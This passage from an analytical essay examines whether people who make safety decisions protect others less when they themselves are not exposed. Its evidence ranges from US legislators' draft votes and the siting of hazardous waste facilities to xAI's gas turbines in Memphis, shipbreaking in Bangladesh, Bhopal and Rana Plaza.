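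The study compares legislators who had a son of draft age with those who had only a daughter of that age, allowing for their total numbers of sons and children. Simply comparing legislators with and without sons would be misleading, because raising sons might itself change a politician's views on war. A child's sex is close to random, so the two groups should vote the same way unless the danger to the son affects their votes.

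In the main sample of 103 votes, legislators with a draft-age son supported conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for those with only daughters of that age. After adjustments, the gap was 7 to 11 percentage points. This may understate the effect of exposure to the draft, because some of the daughters had husbands who could be drafted. The two groups did not differ significantly on votes unrelated to the draft.

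Each bill also set an upper age limit, which ranged from 25 to 45. Among legislators with exactly one son, support for conscription was 18.8 points higher when the son was just over the limit than when he was just under it. An only daughter's age made no such difference.

McGuirk and colleagues also followed the same legislators over time. Legislators were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to support conscription a year after their youngest son passed the limit than a year before he did, relative to legislators whose youngest daughters passed it. That estimate is imprecise, but the estimate for the third year is almost the same and statistically significant. The difference shrank after that.

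The return of a legislator's support once his son was too old to be drafted is good evidence that he had been protecting his own family. Having a son at risk might instead have led him to study the draft more closely and come to think it was wrong. But his son's becoming too old would not have made him forget what he had learned, and other people's sons were still in danger.

The sons also faced much greater danger than the legislators who voted for more flights at Reagan National Airport despite the risk to themselves. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, which is 250 times the yearly risk to the senator in the earlier example. Decision-makers' own exposure to a risk may influence their decisions only when the risk is large enough to worry them.

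Even then, legislators with sons at risk cast most of their votes for conscription. Belonging to the president's party was associated with an 11-point increase in support, about the same as the difference associated with having a draft-age son. Small changes in support could still decide a close vote. The study estimates that 30 of the 88 votes with a majority for conscription would have gone the other way if every legislator had had a draft-age son. These include a 1970 Senate vote on a proposal that would have effectively ended the draft. The estimate assumes that legislators without draft-age sons would have reacted like those who had them.

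Legislators who protect their own sons from the draft can leave other people's sons at greater risk. A vote to draft fewer men makes everyone's son safer. But if Congress is considering raising the age limit from 30 to 35, a legislator with a 32-year-old son can protect him by voting no, which leaves younger men to fill all the places. In 37 votes on changing the age limits, legislators with sons in or near the affected age group were about 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with daughters of that age.

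Politicians' personal exposure to a risk can also put them at odds with voters. Legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when conscription was popular. This disadvantage had disappeared by the Korean and Vietnam wars, when conscription was much less popular.

Factory owners can protect their families more easily than these legislators could. A congressman could try to get his son into the National Guard or use his influence to keep him out of combat, but defeating the bill was the surest protection, and it also spared other men. An owner who worries that a machine will injure his son can give him a job in the office and leave the machine unguarded.

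## Where hazardous plants are sited and who lives beside them

The owner of a hazardous plant can protect his family by living far from it. The elite-victim hypothesis predicts that he will put the plant beside people too poor or powerless to object, and that he may then spend less on running it safely. Most of the research is American. It mostly deals with the first prediction, because it is easier to map a plant than to find out how carefully someone runs it.

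### Warren County and the first surveys

In 1978, someone illegally dumped PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of road in North Carolina. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, where 60% of residents were Black, compared with 22% statewide. Police made more than 500 arrests during the protests that followed, but the landfill went ahead.

GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) describes how North Carolina chose a landfill site. The state considered more than 90 places and wanted one away from large populations, which would put fewer people in danger, whoever they were. Soil tests and other requirements left two equally suitable sites, in Warren and Chatham counties. The Chatham site was public land that the county refused to sell and the state had no power to take. A federal court found that race was not an issue, but Warren's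 residents, who went to court and lost, could not block the landfill as Chatham County had.

GAO found four offsite hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states. In three of the four, most people in the surrounding census area were Black. But GAO did not examine who lived there when the landfills opened, or how these areas compared with the rest of their states. Four cases are also too few to establish a pattern.

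The United Church of Christ, which had joined the Warren County protests, published the first national survey, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, in 1987. It covered commercial facilities, which take other companies' hazardous waste for a fee. Minorities made up an average of 12% of the population in communities without a facility, 24% in communities with one, and 38% in communities with at least two facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or home values did.

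The church also found that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with closed or abandoned toxic waste sites, but so did more than half of all Americans. The pattern does not hold for every kind of waste. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) found that at fewer than half of ordinary municipal landfills, minority or low-income people made up a higher share of the population within a mile than in the rest of the county.

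### Who counts as a neighbour

Early researchers usually compared the census tract or postal area containing a facility with those that had none. This can miss most of the people who live near it. Suppose a waste plant stands just inside the edge of a large tract, in a city of 100,000 people:

| | Residents | Minority residents |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's own tract, within 3 km of the plant | 1,000 | 600 |
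| Plant's own tract, farther away | 3,000 | 400 |
| Next tract, all within 3 km of the plant | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Rest of the city | 93,000 | 18,600 |

Of the 4,000 people who live within 3 km of the plant, 60% belong to minorities, compared with 20% of everyone else in the city. Comparing the plant's own tract with the rest of the city shows a much smaller gap, 25% against 21%, because this method counts 3,000 people who live farther away as neighbours and puts 3,000 people who live within 3 km in the comparison group.

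Mohai and Saha (2015) report in *Which came first, people or pollution?* that 71% of American commercial hazardous waste facilities are within half a mile of their census tract's boundary. The tracts that contain them range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles. Bullard (2007), in *Wasted People*, reports one count based on distance, in which people of colour made up 56% of the population within 3 km of these facilities and 30% farther away.

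Counting residents over a wider area does not always increase the disparity. Of GAO's four landfills, the one exception to the pattern, in Sumter County, South Carolina, was in a census area that was 38% Black. Adding the three areas within about four miles raises the share to 65%. But at a landfill in Chester County, in the same state, adding the nearby areas lowers the Black share from 52% to 41%.

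### Why poor people live near waste

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the simplest is that companies or officials choose minority neighbourhoods out of prejudice. Past discrimination can have the same effect without any prejudice today. If a city once zoned Black districts for industry and lenders refused Black families mortgages elsewhere, a company now looking for an industrial site will tend to find one near Black residents.

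Companies also want cheap land, and poor people live where land is cheap. Or they may look for neighbours who lack the money and political connections to fight a proposal, which is the explanation closest to the elite-victim hypothesis. Finally, the facility may come first. Smells and fear of illness then lower house prices, richer residents leave, and poorer ones move in because they can afford the rent.

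If people move in after a plant is built, economists can argue, much as they do about dangerous jobs, that the neighbours accepted the risk in return for cheaper housing. This argument is convincing only if the neighbours knew about the risk and could have lived elsewhere. Discrimination by landlords and lenders makes the second condition doubtful for many minority families.

Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2019), in *Environmental Justice*, review the evidence for three mechanisms: firms' choice of sites, later moves by households, and discriminatory politics or enforcement. They add a fourth, in which firms and residents reach something like a market bargain. For example, a company might build where residents will accept the smallest payment for putting up with the plant. They conclude that researchers still do not know how much weight to give each mechanism.

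### Which came first

One way to separate these causes is to find out who lived near a site when it opened. In a companion review, Mohai and Saha describe two national studies from the 1990s that compared whole tracts. Both found little evidence either that waste companies had chosen minority areas or that minorities had moved in later. One of them, by Been and Gupta, also found that poorer tracts were less likely to receive a facility.

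Local studies reached different conclusions. In Los Angeles, Pastor and colleagues measured distances and found that waste companies had opened facilities in minority areas, but did not find that minorities had moved in afterwards. Areas where one minority group was replacing another were also more likely to get a facility, perhaps because new neighbours find it harder to organize. In Denver, polluting plants also tended to open in minority areas, but race was generally no longer associated with where they opened once the researchers controlled for income and similar characteristics.

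Mohai and Saha then studied 319 hazardous waste facilities across the United States that opened between 1966 and 1995. When they compared whole census tracts, they found little evidence that minorities were overrepresented near the facilities, as in earlier national studies. When they counted everyone within 3 km, they found that minorities were overrepresented around the time of opening in every period. White residents were leaving these areas and Hispanic and Asian residents were arriving, but this had usually begun before the facility opened. Mohai and Saha therefore suggest that neighbourhood change attracted the facilities, rather than the facilities causing the change.

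They also tested whether race still predicted a facility after controlling for property values, education and occupation:

| Opened | Facilities | Groups whose larger share predicted a facility | Did low property values predict one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 26 | Hispanic | No |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | None | No |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | Black, Hispanic, Asian | No |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | Black, Hispanic | Yes |
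| 1986–1990 | 58 | Hispanic, Asian | Yes |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | Asian | Yes |

Mohai and Saha conclude that racial discrimination and weak political resistance explain the disparities best. The results for 1976 to 1990 support this conclusion, but those for the early 1970s do not, and cheap land clearly mattered from 1981. In every period, the occupations of a neighbourhood's residents also helped to predict whether it got a facility. Until 1985, neighbourhoods with more manual workers or fewer professionals were more likely to get one, which could mean that they had less political influence or that companies wanted to be near workers. After 1985, neighbourhoods with fewer professionals were still more likely to get one, but so were those with fewer manual workers, which makes it less likely that companies were seeking nearby workers in those years.

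The statistical tests may also make these results look too certain. They count every tract near a facility as a separate case, so one company's siting decision can count several times. For many facilities, the nearest census was also taken a few years after they opened, by which time some residents could have moved.

The timing of the disparity in Michigan is better evidence for the role of political resistance. In an earlier study, Saha and Mohai found no racial or economic disparity in where waste facilities opened there until the 1970s. The disparity grew in the 1980s, after buried chemicals found at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York state, had alarmed the country. They argue that affluent white communities learned to fight proposed facilities, so companies turned to communities that could not. If so, as people learned more about the hazard, those with political power used that knowledge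 to protect themselves, and others were exposed instead.

Power plants have a different history. *The Social Life Cycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting* covers fossil-fuel plants in the United States from 1900 to 2020 and finds little evidence that companies tended to build in counties with larger Black populations, except in the 1970s and 1980s. But 50 to 70 years after a county got its first plant, the Black share of its population had risen by an average of 4 percentage points. Counties are an even cruder measure than tracts of who lives near a plant, and some newcomers may have come for industrial jobs rather than cheap housing.

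Studies of individual households also suggest that later moves affect who lives near hazardous plants. Mohai and Saha describe one that followed American families from 1991 to 2007. Among families who moved often, white families tended to go to less and less polluted tracts, while Black families went to more polluted ones, even after controlling for socioeconomic differences. In Los Angeles, *Meeting Urban Housing Needs* found that white residents were more likely than others to leave areas with toxic emissions and less likely to move into them.

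### Accidents at chemical plants

None of this shows whether companies run their plants less safely when the neighbours are poor or Black. Elliott, Wang and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Environmental justice*, using the five-year accident histories that American plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must file. They distinguished location risk, the risk that a community has such a plant, from operations risk, the risk that the plant has an accident.

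Suppose one county has ten plants, each with a 1% chance of an accident in a year, and another has five, each with a 2% chance. Both counties should expect an average of one accident every ten years, even though each plant in the second is twice as likely to have one.

Elliott and colleagues found that plants in counties with large Black populations tended to be bigger and to hold more chemicals, and that they had more accidents even after allowing for these differences. The bigger plants tended to be in counties with higher incomes, though also with more inequality, so these results do not show that companies put the riskiest plants in the poorest counties.

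The higher accident rate is consistent with less spending on safety, but it could have other causes, such as older plants or more difficult processes in heavily Black counties. County figures also do not show who lives right beside the plants. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Poorest U.S. Minorities at Highest Risk of Chemical Accidents*, a 2014 report by environmental groups found that the Black share of the population nearest to chemical plants was 75% greater than in the country as a whole, and the Latino share 60% greater. To show that owners take less care at these plants, researchers would need to compare maintenance, staffing and inspections at similar plants with different neighbours.

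### Water and sewers in segregated cities

Black residents do not always get less protection, even from openly racist governments. Between about 1880 and 1925, Southern cities gave them far worse schools and policing than white residents. But Troesken (2004), in *Water, Race, and Disease*, found much less discrimination in public water and sewer service than one would expect for that period.

*The Limits of Jim Crow* (Troesken 2002) considers whether white fear of epidemics and the degree of residential segregation explain which Black households cities connected to water and sewer pipes. Typhoid spreads through water and food contaminated with sewage. Where Black and white families lived on the same streets, leaving out the Black houses would have kept a source of infection next to the white ones. A more segregated city could stop the pipes at the edge of a Black district. Troesken's map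 of Savannah in about 1900 shows several mostly Black neighbourhoods without sewers.

The decision-makers were themselves exposed to infection, and their fear of it protected people they had no wish to help. But cost could also explain why Black residents of mixed streets got water service. A water main under a mixed street passes the Black houses anyway, so leaving them out saves little. Comparing mixed and segregated cities therefore cannot distinguish fear of infection from cost. Evidence on whether Black residents of mixed streets also got services such as paving and street lights would help, because these cost little extra to share but do not prevent typhoid.

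Troesken (2001), in *Race, Disease, and the Provision of Water in American Cities, 1889–1921*, found that public ownership of waterworks reduced waterborne disease only slightly among white residents but sharply among Black ones. His evidence included typhoid rates, records from 14 towns in North Carolina, and the history of New Orleans, which took over its water system in 1908. Most Black Southerners could not vote, so their political power is unlikely to explain why they benefited more. A private company earned nothing by preventing an infection from spreading from a Black household to the white family next door, whereas a city government had to answer to that white family. Private companies may also have avoided Black districts because the residents could not pay much.

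Rich people have less reason to protect poor people from air pollution because it usually weakens with distance. A family that can afford to live far from a chimney avoids much of the danger without cleaning the air for anyone else.

### Federal policy since 2017

In 1987, the United Church of Christ urged the president to make federal agencies consider how their policies affected minority communities. President Clinton issued an order of this kind in 1994, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two months later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would close its environmental justice offices.

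The rules for preventing chemical accidents have also changed with each administration. The EPA strengthened them in 2017. A year later it proposed to remove all the new prevention measures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2018), an advocacy group, although plants had reported 458 accidents between 2014 and 2016. The EPA tightened the rules again in 2024 and said in March 2025 that it would reconsider them. People who live near chemical plants are the kind of diffuse group that Olson expected to lose to a few companies, so their race may have little to do with these changes. But Black and Latino people are overrepresented near the plants, so weaker rules increase the danger to them most.

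### The gas turbines at Memphis

In June 2024, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, opened a data center called Colossus in South Memphis. According to lawyers for the NAACP, xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines without air permits. The area already had a long history of pollution. In 1987, the United Church of Christ counted 173 closed or abandoned toxic waste sites around Memphis, more than in any other metropolitan area it named.

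After the NAACP's lawyers threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the turbines that had no permits, according to International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. But the company built a second data center just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and powered it the same way. In April 2026, the NAACP sued over 27 turbines there. Mississippi had issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March, but by July another 59 were reportedly running without one.

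Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, estimates that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, along with 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Nicholas Mailloux, an air-quality researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that about half the plant would emit as much nitrogen oxide as some of the most polluting gas power plants in the country. These are estimates of emissions, and how much pollution the neighbours breathe also depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust and how often the turbines run.

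xAI denies wrongdoing. It argues that the NAACP has no standing to sue and that its computers are essential to the US government and millions of other users, according to International Business Times UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*. The Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, citing national security and the economy.

The complaint describes the nearby communities as predominantly Black, with high rates of respiratory illness, but this does not show that xAI took less care because of who lived there. The company wanted electricity faster than the local grid could supply it, and it might have run the same turbines beside richer people. A better test would compare how AI companies power their data centers in places with similar electricity shortages but different neighbours.

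The case is more useful as evidence of how much power victims have. A resident with asthma would struggle to prove that a particular turbine caused it, especially in a city with many other sources of pollution. A citizen suit under the Clean Air Act avoids much of this problem, because the plaintiffs can win by showing that the turbines needed permits and did not have them. The plaintiffs are asking for penalties, pollution controls and an order to stop the turbines until xAI complies. xAI says such an order would force it to shut down abruptly, so the threat of one could matter much more to the company than a claim for medical bills.

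On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's argument that the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over data center pollution was unconstitutional. The argument could have limited private suits under other environmental laws too (Jones 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The court has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company must face the suit (Chen 2026, *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*).

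## Moving hazardous work to poorer countries

A company that meets resistance to a plant in one district can try another district or send the work abroad. The people it endangers abroad cannot vote in its home country, can seldom sue in its home courts, and usually accept less money for danger. If victims' power affects how much companies invest in safety, we would expect some hazardous work to move to poorer countries and companies to take less care there.

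### How an old ship reaches a beach

Shipbreaking means taking old ships apart, mainly for their steel. Human Rights Watch's *Trading Lives for Profit* (2023) follows a cargo ship, the Max, from its Greek owner to Bangladesh. In June 2021 the owner sold the ship to a cash buyer, a dealer in end-of-life ships, who made sure that it was outside European waters and flying the flag of the Comoros, an African island state, when it left for scrapping.

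The ship reached Chattogram on 10 July. Yards there use a method called beaching, in which a crew drives the ship onto the sand at full speed at high tide and workers take it apart where it lies. They cut through the hull and pipes with torches and carry away the steel, some barefoot or wearing socks as gloves. On 23 August a pipe exploded as Mohammed Biplob was cutting it, and the blast broke his back. He said nobody had checked the pipe for gas. The yard paid for eight days of treatment and gave him about $160, although Bangladeshi law entitled him to nearly $2,000.

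A dry dock or pier is safer because cranes can do the lifting, ambulances can reach the injured, and oil does not run into the sea, but it costs more. Many South Asian yards save on such things and can offer more than double what yards in Turkey, their closest competitors, pay for a ship. Much of the money saved on safety therefore goes to the shipowner.

### Counting ships and deaths

The most widely used figures come from the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a coalition that campaigns against beaching. The table combines figures from its *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2024* (2025) and *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026).

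| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships dismantled worldwide | 409 | 321 |
| Ships dismantled in South Asia | 255 | 214 |
| South Asia's share of tonnage | 80% | 85% |
| Recorded deaths in South Asia | 9 | 11 |
| Recorded injuries in South Asia | 45 | 62 |

Most of the ships sent to South Asia went to Bangladesh and India. The true number of accidents is probably higher, because yards and governments there do not publish their own figures. According to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Shipbreaking Quarterly Update #2* (2026), the coalition relies on local sources and news reports, and nobody collects data on the diseases workers develop later.

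The Bangladesh Institute of Labour Studies keeps a separate count of shipbreaking deaths in Bangladesh, which Prothom Alo's *Shipbreaking industry sees 150 workers killed in 12 years* lists by year. Deaths averaged about 18 a year from 2015 to 2019, fell to seven a year from 2022 to 2024 and to four in 2025, then rose to 13 in 2026 by mid-October. The yards may have become safer after 2019, but shipowners were also scrapping fewer ships because high shipping rates made old ones worth keeping.

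Human Rights Watch estimates the Bangladeshi workforce at about 20,000. At that size, seven deaths a year would be 0.35 per thousand workers, about nine times the average for American private industry in 2019. The real rate could be higher, since some yards have denied that men who died had ever worked for them.

### What a change of flag achieves

Two sets of rules should keep most European ships off these beaches. The Basel Convention of 1989 regulates trade in hazardous waste, and an amendment in force since 2019 bans rich countries from exporting it to poorer ones. But a ship becomes waste only once its owner clearly intends to scrap it, so an owner can avoid the ban by saying that the ship is going for repair or that the buyer will keep using it.

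The European Union also requires ships that fly a member state's flag to be scrapped at a yard on its approved list. Owners can avoid this rule by switching to a non-EU flag. In 2022, European companies owned more than 30% of the world's fleet, but less than 5% of it flew an EU flag when sold for scrap, according to Human Rights Watch. The gas carrier Seapeak Asia changed its flag from Spain to the Bahamas in September 2025 and to St Kitts and Nevis in December. Local sources told the NGO Shipbreaking Platform that two workers died when the ship was beached in Bangladesh.

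The sale also protects the owner from lawsuits. Cash buyers often hold a ship through a shell company that may own little else, so an injured worker who traced the ship to that company might find nothing to collect. The shell company is a deliberately created example of Shavell's judgment-proof firm. Human Rights Watch wants the European rules to keep applying to the real owner for at least two years after a sale. It also favours charging ships that trade in European waters a fee, which the last owner would get back only if an approved yard recycled the ship.

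### The Hong Kong Convention

Countries adopted the Hong Kong Convention through the International Maritime Organization in 2009, and it took effect on 26 June 2025. A ship sent for recycling must carry an inventory of its hazardous materials, and the yard must prepare a plan for dismantling that particular ship (gCaptain's *Hong Kong Convention Enters Into Force*). The government of the country where the yard is located must ensure that the yard complies. Existing ships have until June 2030 to get their inventories certified, according to Bureau Veritas (2025), a company that inspects ships. The treaty had 24 member countries when it took effect, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Turkey (Container News' *New chapter in ship recycling begins* (2025)).

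Critics object that the treaty allows beaching and does not require owners to remove toxic materials before a ship's last voyage. If the authorities raise no objection to a yard's plan within two weeks, the plan counts as approved. BIMCO (2026), a shipowners' association, is more positive. It calls the treaty a turning point and notes that Indian yards began to improve in 2012.

On 14 August 2026, toxic gas killed ten workers inside a gas carrier at Ferdous Steel, a certified yard in Chattogram. One was 17. A local fire official said that some companies skip the cleaning that removes such gas to save money (Sakib 2026, *Toxic gas leak kills at least 8 workers at Bangladesh shipbreaking yard*). A government investigation found that someone had declared a tank safe without a proper inspection, and that the yard had no safety manager, doctor or rescue team present that day.

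This disaster alone does not prove that certification is useless. According to The Maritime Executive's *Nine Killed in Toxic Gas Accident at HKC-Certified Shipbreaking Yard*, 23 of Bangladesh's 31 yards have a certificate, so most accidents would happen at certified yards even if certification helped somewhat. Comparing death rates at yards with and without certificates would be more informative. But inspectors had found safety problems at Ferdous Steel six months before the accident and had taken the company to court in July, and they still could not make the yard safe in time. An official told Prothom Alo that the government lacked the capacity to oversee the industry and inspected two or three yards a month.

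Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2024) reports that an explosion killed six workers at another certified yard, SN Corporation, in September 2024. The yard had received its certificate a few months earlier. The president of the yard owners' association says the association has responded to the accidents by starting work on new safety guidelines and training centres.

The European Commission proposed adding two Indian yards that break up ships on the beach to its list of approved shipbreaking yards. On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament objected by 377 votes to 214, according to PortNews' *European Parliament votes to keep two Indian shipbreaking yards off EU list* (2026). The vote does not bind the Commission, and member states still have to decide on the proposal.

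Shipowners argue that inspectors found the yards compliant and that a yard's location should not matter if the yard protects its workers. Opponents reply in the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *European Parliament says NO to beaching on the European List* (2026) that nobody can contain a spill on tidal mud and that no EU country allows beaching at home. In June 2026, heavy fuel oil from a beached ship at a prominent Indian yard spread about 10 kilometres along the coast.

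The opponents had powerful allies with other motives. European recyclers called the vote a win for competitiveness, and SteelOrbis' *EUROFER warns Indian ship recycling yard approvals could undermine EU scrap supply* reports that steelmakers want the scrap to stay in Europe. Wansley's advice to recruit one interest group against another seems to have worked here. But the vote may not help South Asian workers much. Anil Sharma, who owns the large cash buyer GMS, predicted that shipowners would keep using Asian yards (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026)). European approval does not guarantee safety either. In April 2026 a falling piece of metal killed a worker at an approved yard in Aliağa, Turkey, the fourth fatal accident there in six months.

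### Bhopal and its sister plant

Shipowners sell their ships before the dangerous work of dismantling them begins, but Union Carbide, an American chemical company, kept a 50.9% share in the firm that ran the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city. The Indian government later recognized about 5,300 deaths, but campaigners put the number several times higher.

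Several safety systems failed together. Managers had switched off the refrigeration unit meant to keep the tank cold, and the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service for repairs. According to a 1985 review of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the pressure also overwhelmed the scrubber, a device for neutralizing the gas. A water curtain reached about 100 feet high, but the gas passed some 30 feet above it. Everyone forgot the buses that the plant had for evacuating the neighbours.

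Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. The American plant kept its tanks refrigerated and had computerized monitoring, while operators at Bhopal had to check gauges themselves. The contrast seems to show that a company takes less care where victims have less power, though financial trouble could explain some of the neglect, as with Savage's struggling airlines. The Bhopal plant was losing money, and its managers had been cutting staff and maintenance.

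The neighbours of Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, were a largely Black community around a historically Black college, not a privileged group. The plant was not especially safe. The EPA counted 28 leaks of methyl isocyanate there in the five years before Bhopal, all much smaller than the Bhopal leak. In August 1985, after the company had spent millions of dollars on improvements, a leak of another chemical sent about 135 people for medical treatment. The difference in safety between the Institute and Bhopal plants is therefore probably due more to American regulators, courts and company finances than to the social standing of their neighbours.

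Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Ashok Kalelkar, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, argued in a 1988 study for the company that a disgruntled worker had removed a gauge and attached a water hose directly to the tank. Indian investigators and former employees thought water had more likely leaked in while workers were washing nearby pipes without first sealing them off. Kalelkar replied that water could not have reached the tank by that route. The company never brought the alleged saboteur to court, so no judge tested its evidence against him. Even if its account is right, a plant that stores such a dangerous chemical needs refrigeration, a scrubber and a flare that work in an emergency.

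In 1986 an American judge sent the Bhopal victims' lawsuits against Union Carbide to India. The Indian government sought more than $3 billion but settled in 1989 for $470 million. If its claim was a fair measure of the harm, the company paid for about 15% of it. Governments rarely start with a low claim, so the true share may have been higher. The settlement came to about $820, before interest, for each of the roughly 570,000 people who eventually received compensation. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven Indian former managers and sentenced them to two years in prison. Warren Anderson, the company's American chairman, never stood trial.

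The disaster also led Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, after the leak at Institute had shown that Americans were in danger too. The law required companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they stored, and it required many factories to publish their yearly toxic emissions. India passed a broad environmental law the same year but had far fewer inspectors to enforce it.

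The American law provides some evidence on traceability, because it changed what people knew without changing who lived near the factories. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies listed in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published. Investors evidently expected the information to cost polluters money, but the fall in share prices does not show that the factories became cleaner.

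### The argument of the Summers memo

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo, drafted by his colleague Lant Pritchett, arguing that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. Summers later said the passage was meant to sharpen a debate and was not a recommendation.

In its main argument, the memo measured the cost of illness and death by victims' lost earnings, which are lowest where wages are lowest. It also argued that the first units of pollution do less harm than later ones, so the clean air of thinly populated countries was going to waste. Finally, it claimed that people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer, and that a slight risk of cancer in old age matters less where many children die before age five.

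Viscusi's estimates of the value of a statistical life illustrate the main argument. Suppose that a factory process kills one worker a year, and that a filter costing $1 million a year would prevent the death. The filter is worth buying in a high-income country, where the life is valued at $6.4 million, but not in a low-income country, where it is valued at $107,000. Moving the process and leaving out the filter saves $1 million and does harm valued at $107,000, so the two countries could share a gain of $893,000 and both be better off.

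Moving hazardous work to a poorer country benefits both sides only if the people at risk agree to it. Shipbreaking workers in Bangladesh told Human Rights Watch that yards had made them sign contracts they could not read, or blank sheets of paper. Researchers estimate that 13% of the workers are children. Most of those interviewed earned less than the legal minimum, so they were probably not fully paid for the danger. Some workers, including fishermen whose nets had been torn by arriving ships, had still chosen shipbreaking because their alternatives were worse. Those who kept fishing had not agreed to bear the damage, and yard owners refused to pay for their nets.

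They also have to know the risk. Many ships arrive without a proper list of the asbestos and other poisons on board. Few people in Bhopal knew what the factory stored or that a wet cloth over the face might have helped them.

The gains also have to reach the workers. Bangladesh benefits from shipbreaking, which supplies more than half of its steel and adds an estimated $2 billion to its economy, but much of the saving goes to foreign shipowners, who receive higher prices for their ships. After the Ferdous Steel disaster, bereaved families received 1 million taka each, about four years' pay at the legal minimum for a cutter. Relative to wages, that is more generous than New Jersey's 1911 law, though it followed a disaster that drew national attention. Biplob's $160 was less than one month's pay at the same minimum.

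The memo's point about empty land fares no better. Bhopal and Chattogram are crowded, because industry follows cheap labour, ports and customers.

In the memo, Summers anticipated moral objections and warned that people could use arguments about rights, fairness and missing markets against almost every proposal the Bank made for freer trade. The warning is fair when those arguments are used as slogans, but they have more force against trade in toxic waste than against trade in most goods. A country that imports cloth can see what it is getting, and the people who wear it have usually paid for it, whereas the dangers of waste may be hard to see and may fall on people who had no part in the deal.

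### Do strict rules drive industry abroad?

Economists call a country that attracts dirty industry through weak rules a pollution haven. Early studies found little evidence of pollution havens. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger concluded in 1991 that the cost of controlling pollution did not noticeably affect what the United States imported from Mexico. For most factories, this cost was small compared with wages, transport and access to customers.

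Later studies found larger effects by following the same industries over time. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), found that American imports from Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986 grew most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. Rema Hanna (2010) found that American clean-air rules led multinational companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5%, but the companies did not especially favour poor countries.

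In the clearest case, a tighter American limit on airborne lead moved some of the harm from American neighbourhoods to Mexican ones. The change, made in 2009, mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply and Mexican recycling plants increased their output. Babies born within two miles of those plants became less healthy compared with babies born slightly farther away.

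Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that emissions of the main air pollutants from American manufacturing fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, mainly because factories made the same products more cleanly, not because production moved abroad. Strict rules seem to drive work abroad chiefly when safety is a large part of its cost and the work is easy to move. Shipbreaking meets both conditions, and it is easy to move because the ship can sail to the yard. But cheap labour and local demand for steel would attract ships to South Asia even without weak rules.

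### Rana Plaza and the clothing brands

On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. The next day, a bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but the clothing factories upstairs ordered their workers back. The building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Both the bank and the factories knew about the cracks, but the factories also had export orders to finish, so their managers' decision may reflect pressure from buyers as well as the workers' lack of power.

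Unions had already proposed a binding safety agreement to the foreign brands that bought from Bangladesh, but only two companies had signed it. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens signed a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published the results. Brands had to ensure that factories could afford repairs, and stop buying from any that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

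The Accord reported that, within five years, factories had corrected more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections. There is no comparison group to show how many of these repairs they would have made anyway, but few factories had been fitting fire doors or strengthening columns before 2013. The victims had gained a claim on foreign companies that feared for their reputations and had signed an enforceable contract, though they had no more power at home than before.

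The factories may have borne much of the cost themselves. Mark Anner found in *Binding Power* (2018) that the real price American buyers paid for Bangladeshi trousers fell by about 13% after the collapse, which may have left factories with less money for repairs.

Shipowners are harder to pressure in this way than clothing brands, which put their names on their products and need suppliers every season. A shipowner sells each ship once, through a dealer, and most people could not name the owner.

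Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested buyers' influence more rigorously in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many existed only on paper. Boudreau worked with 29 companies in the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, the Accord's rival, which many North American brands had joined. She randomly chose which of 84 factories would be the first to face the buyers' programme for making the committees work.

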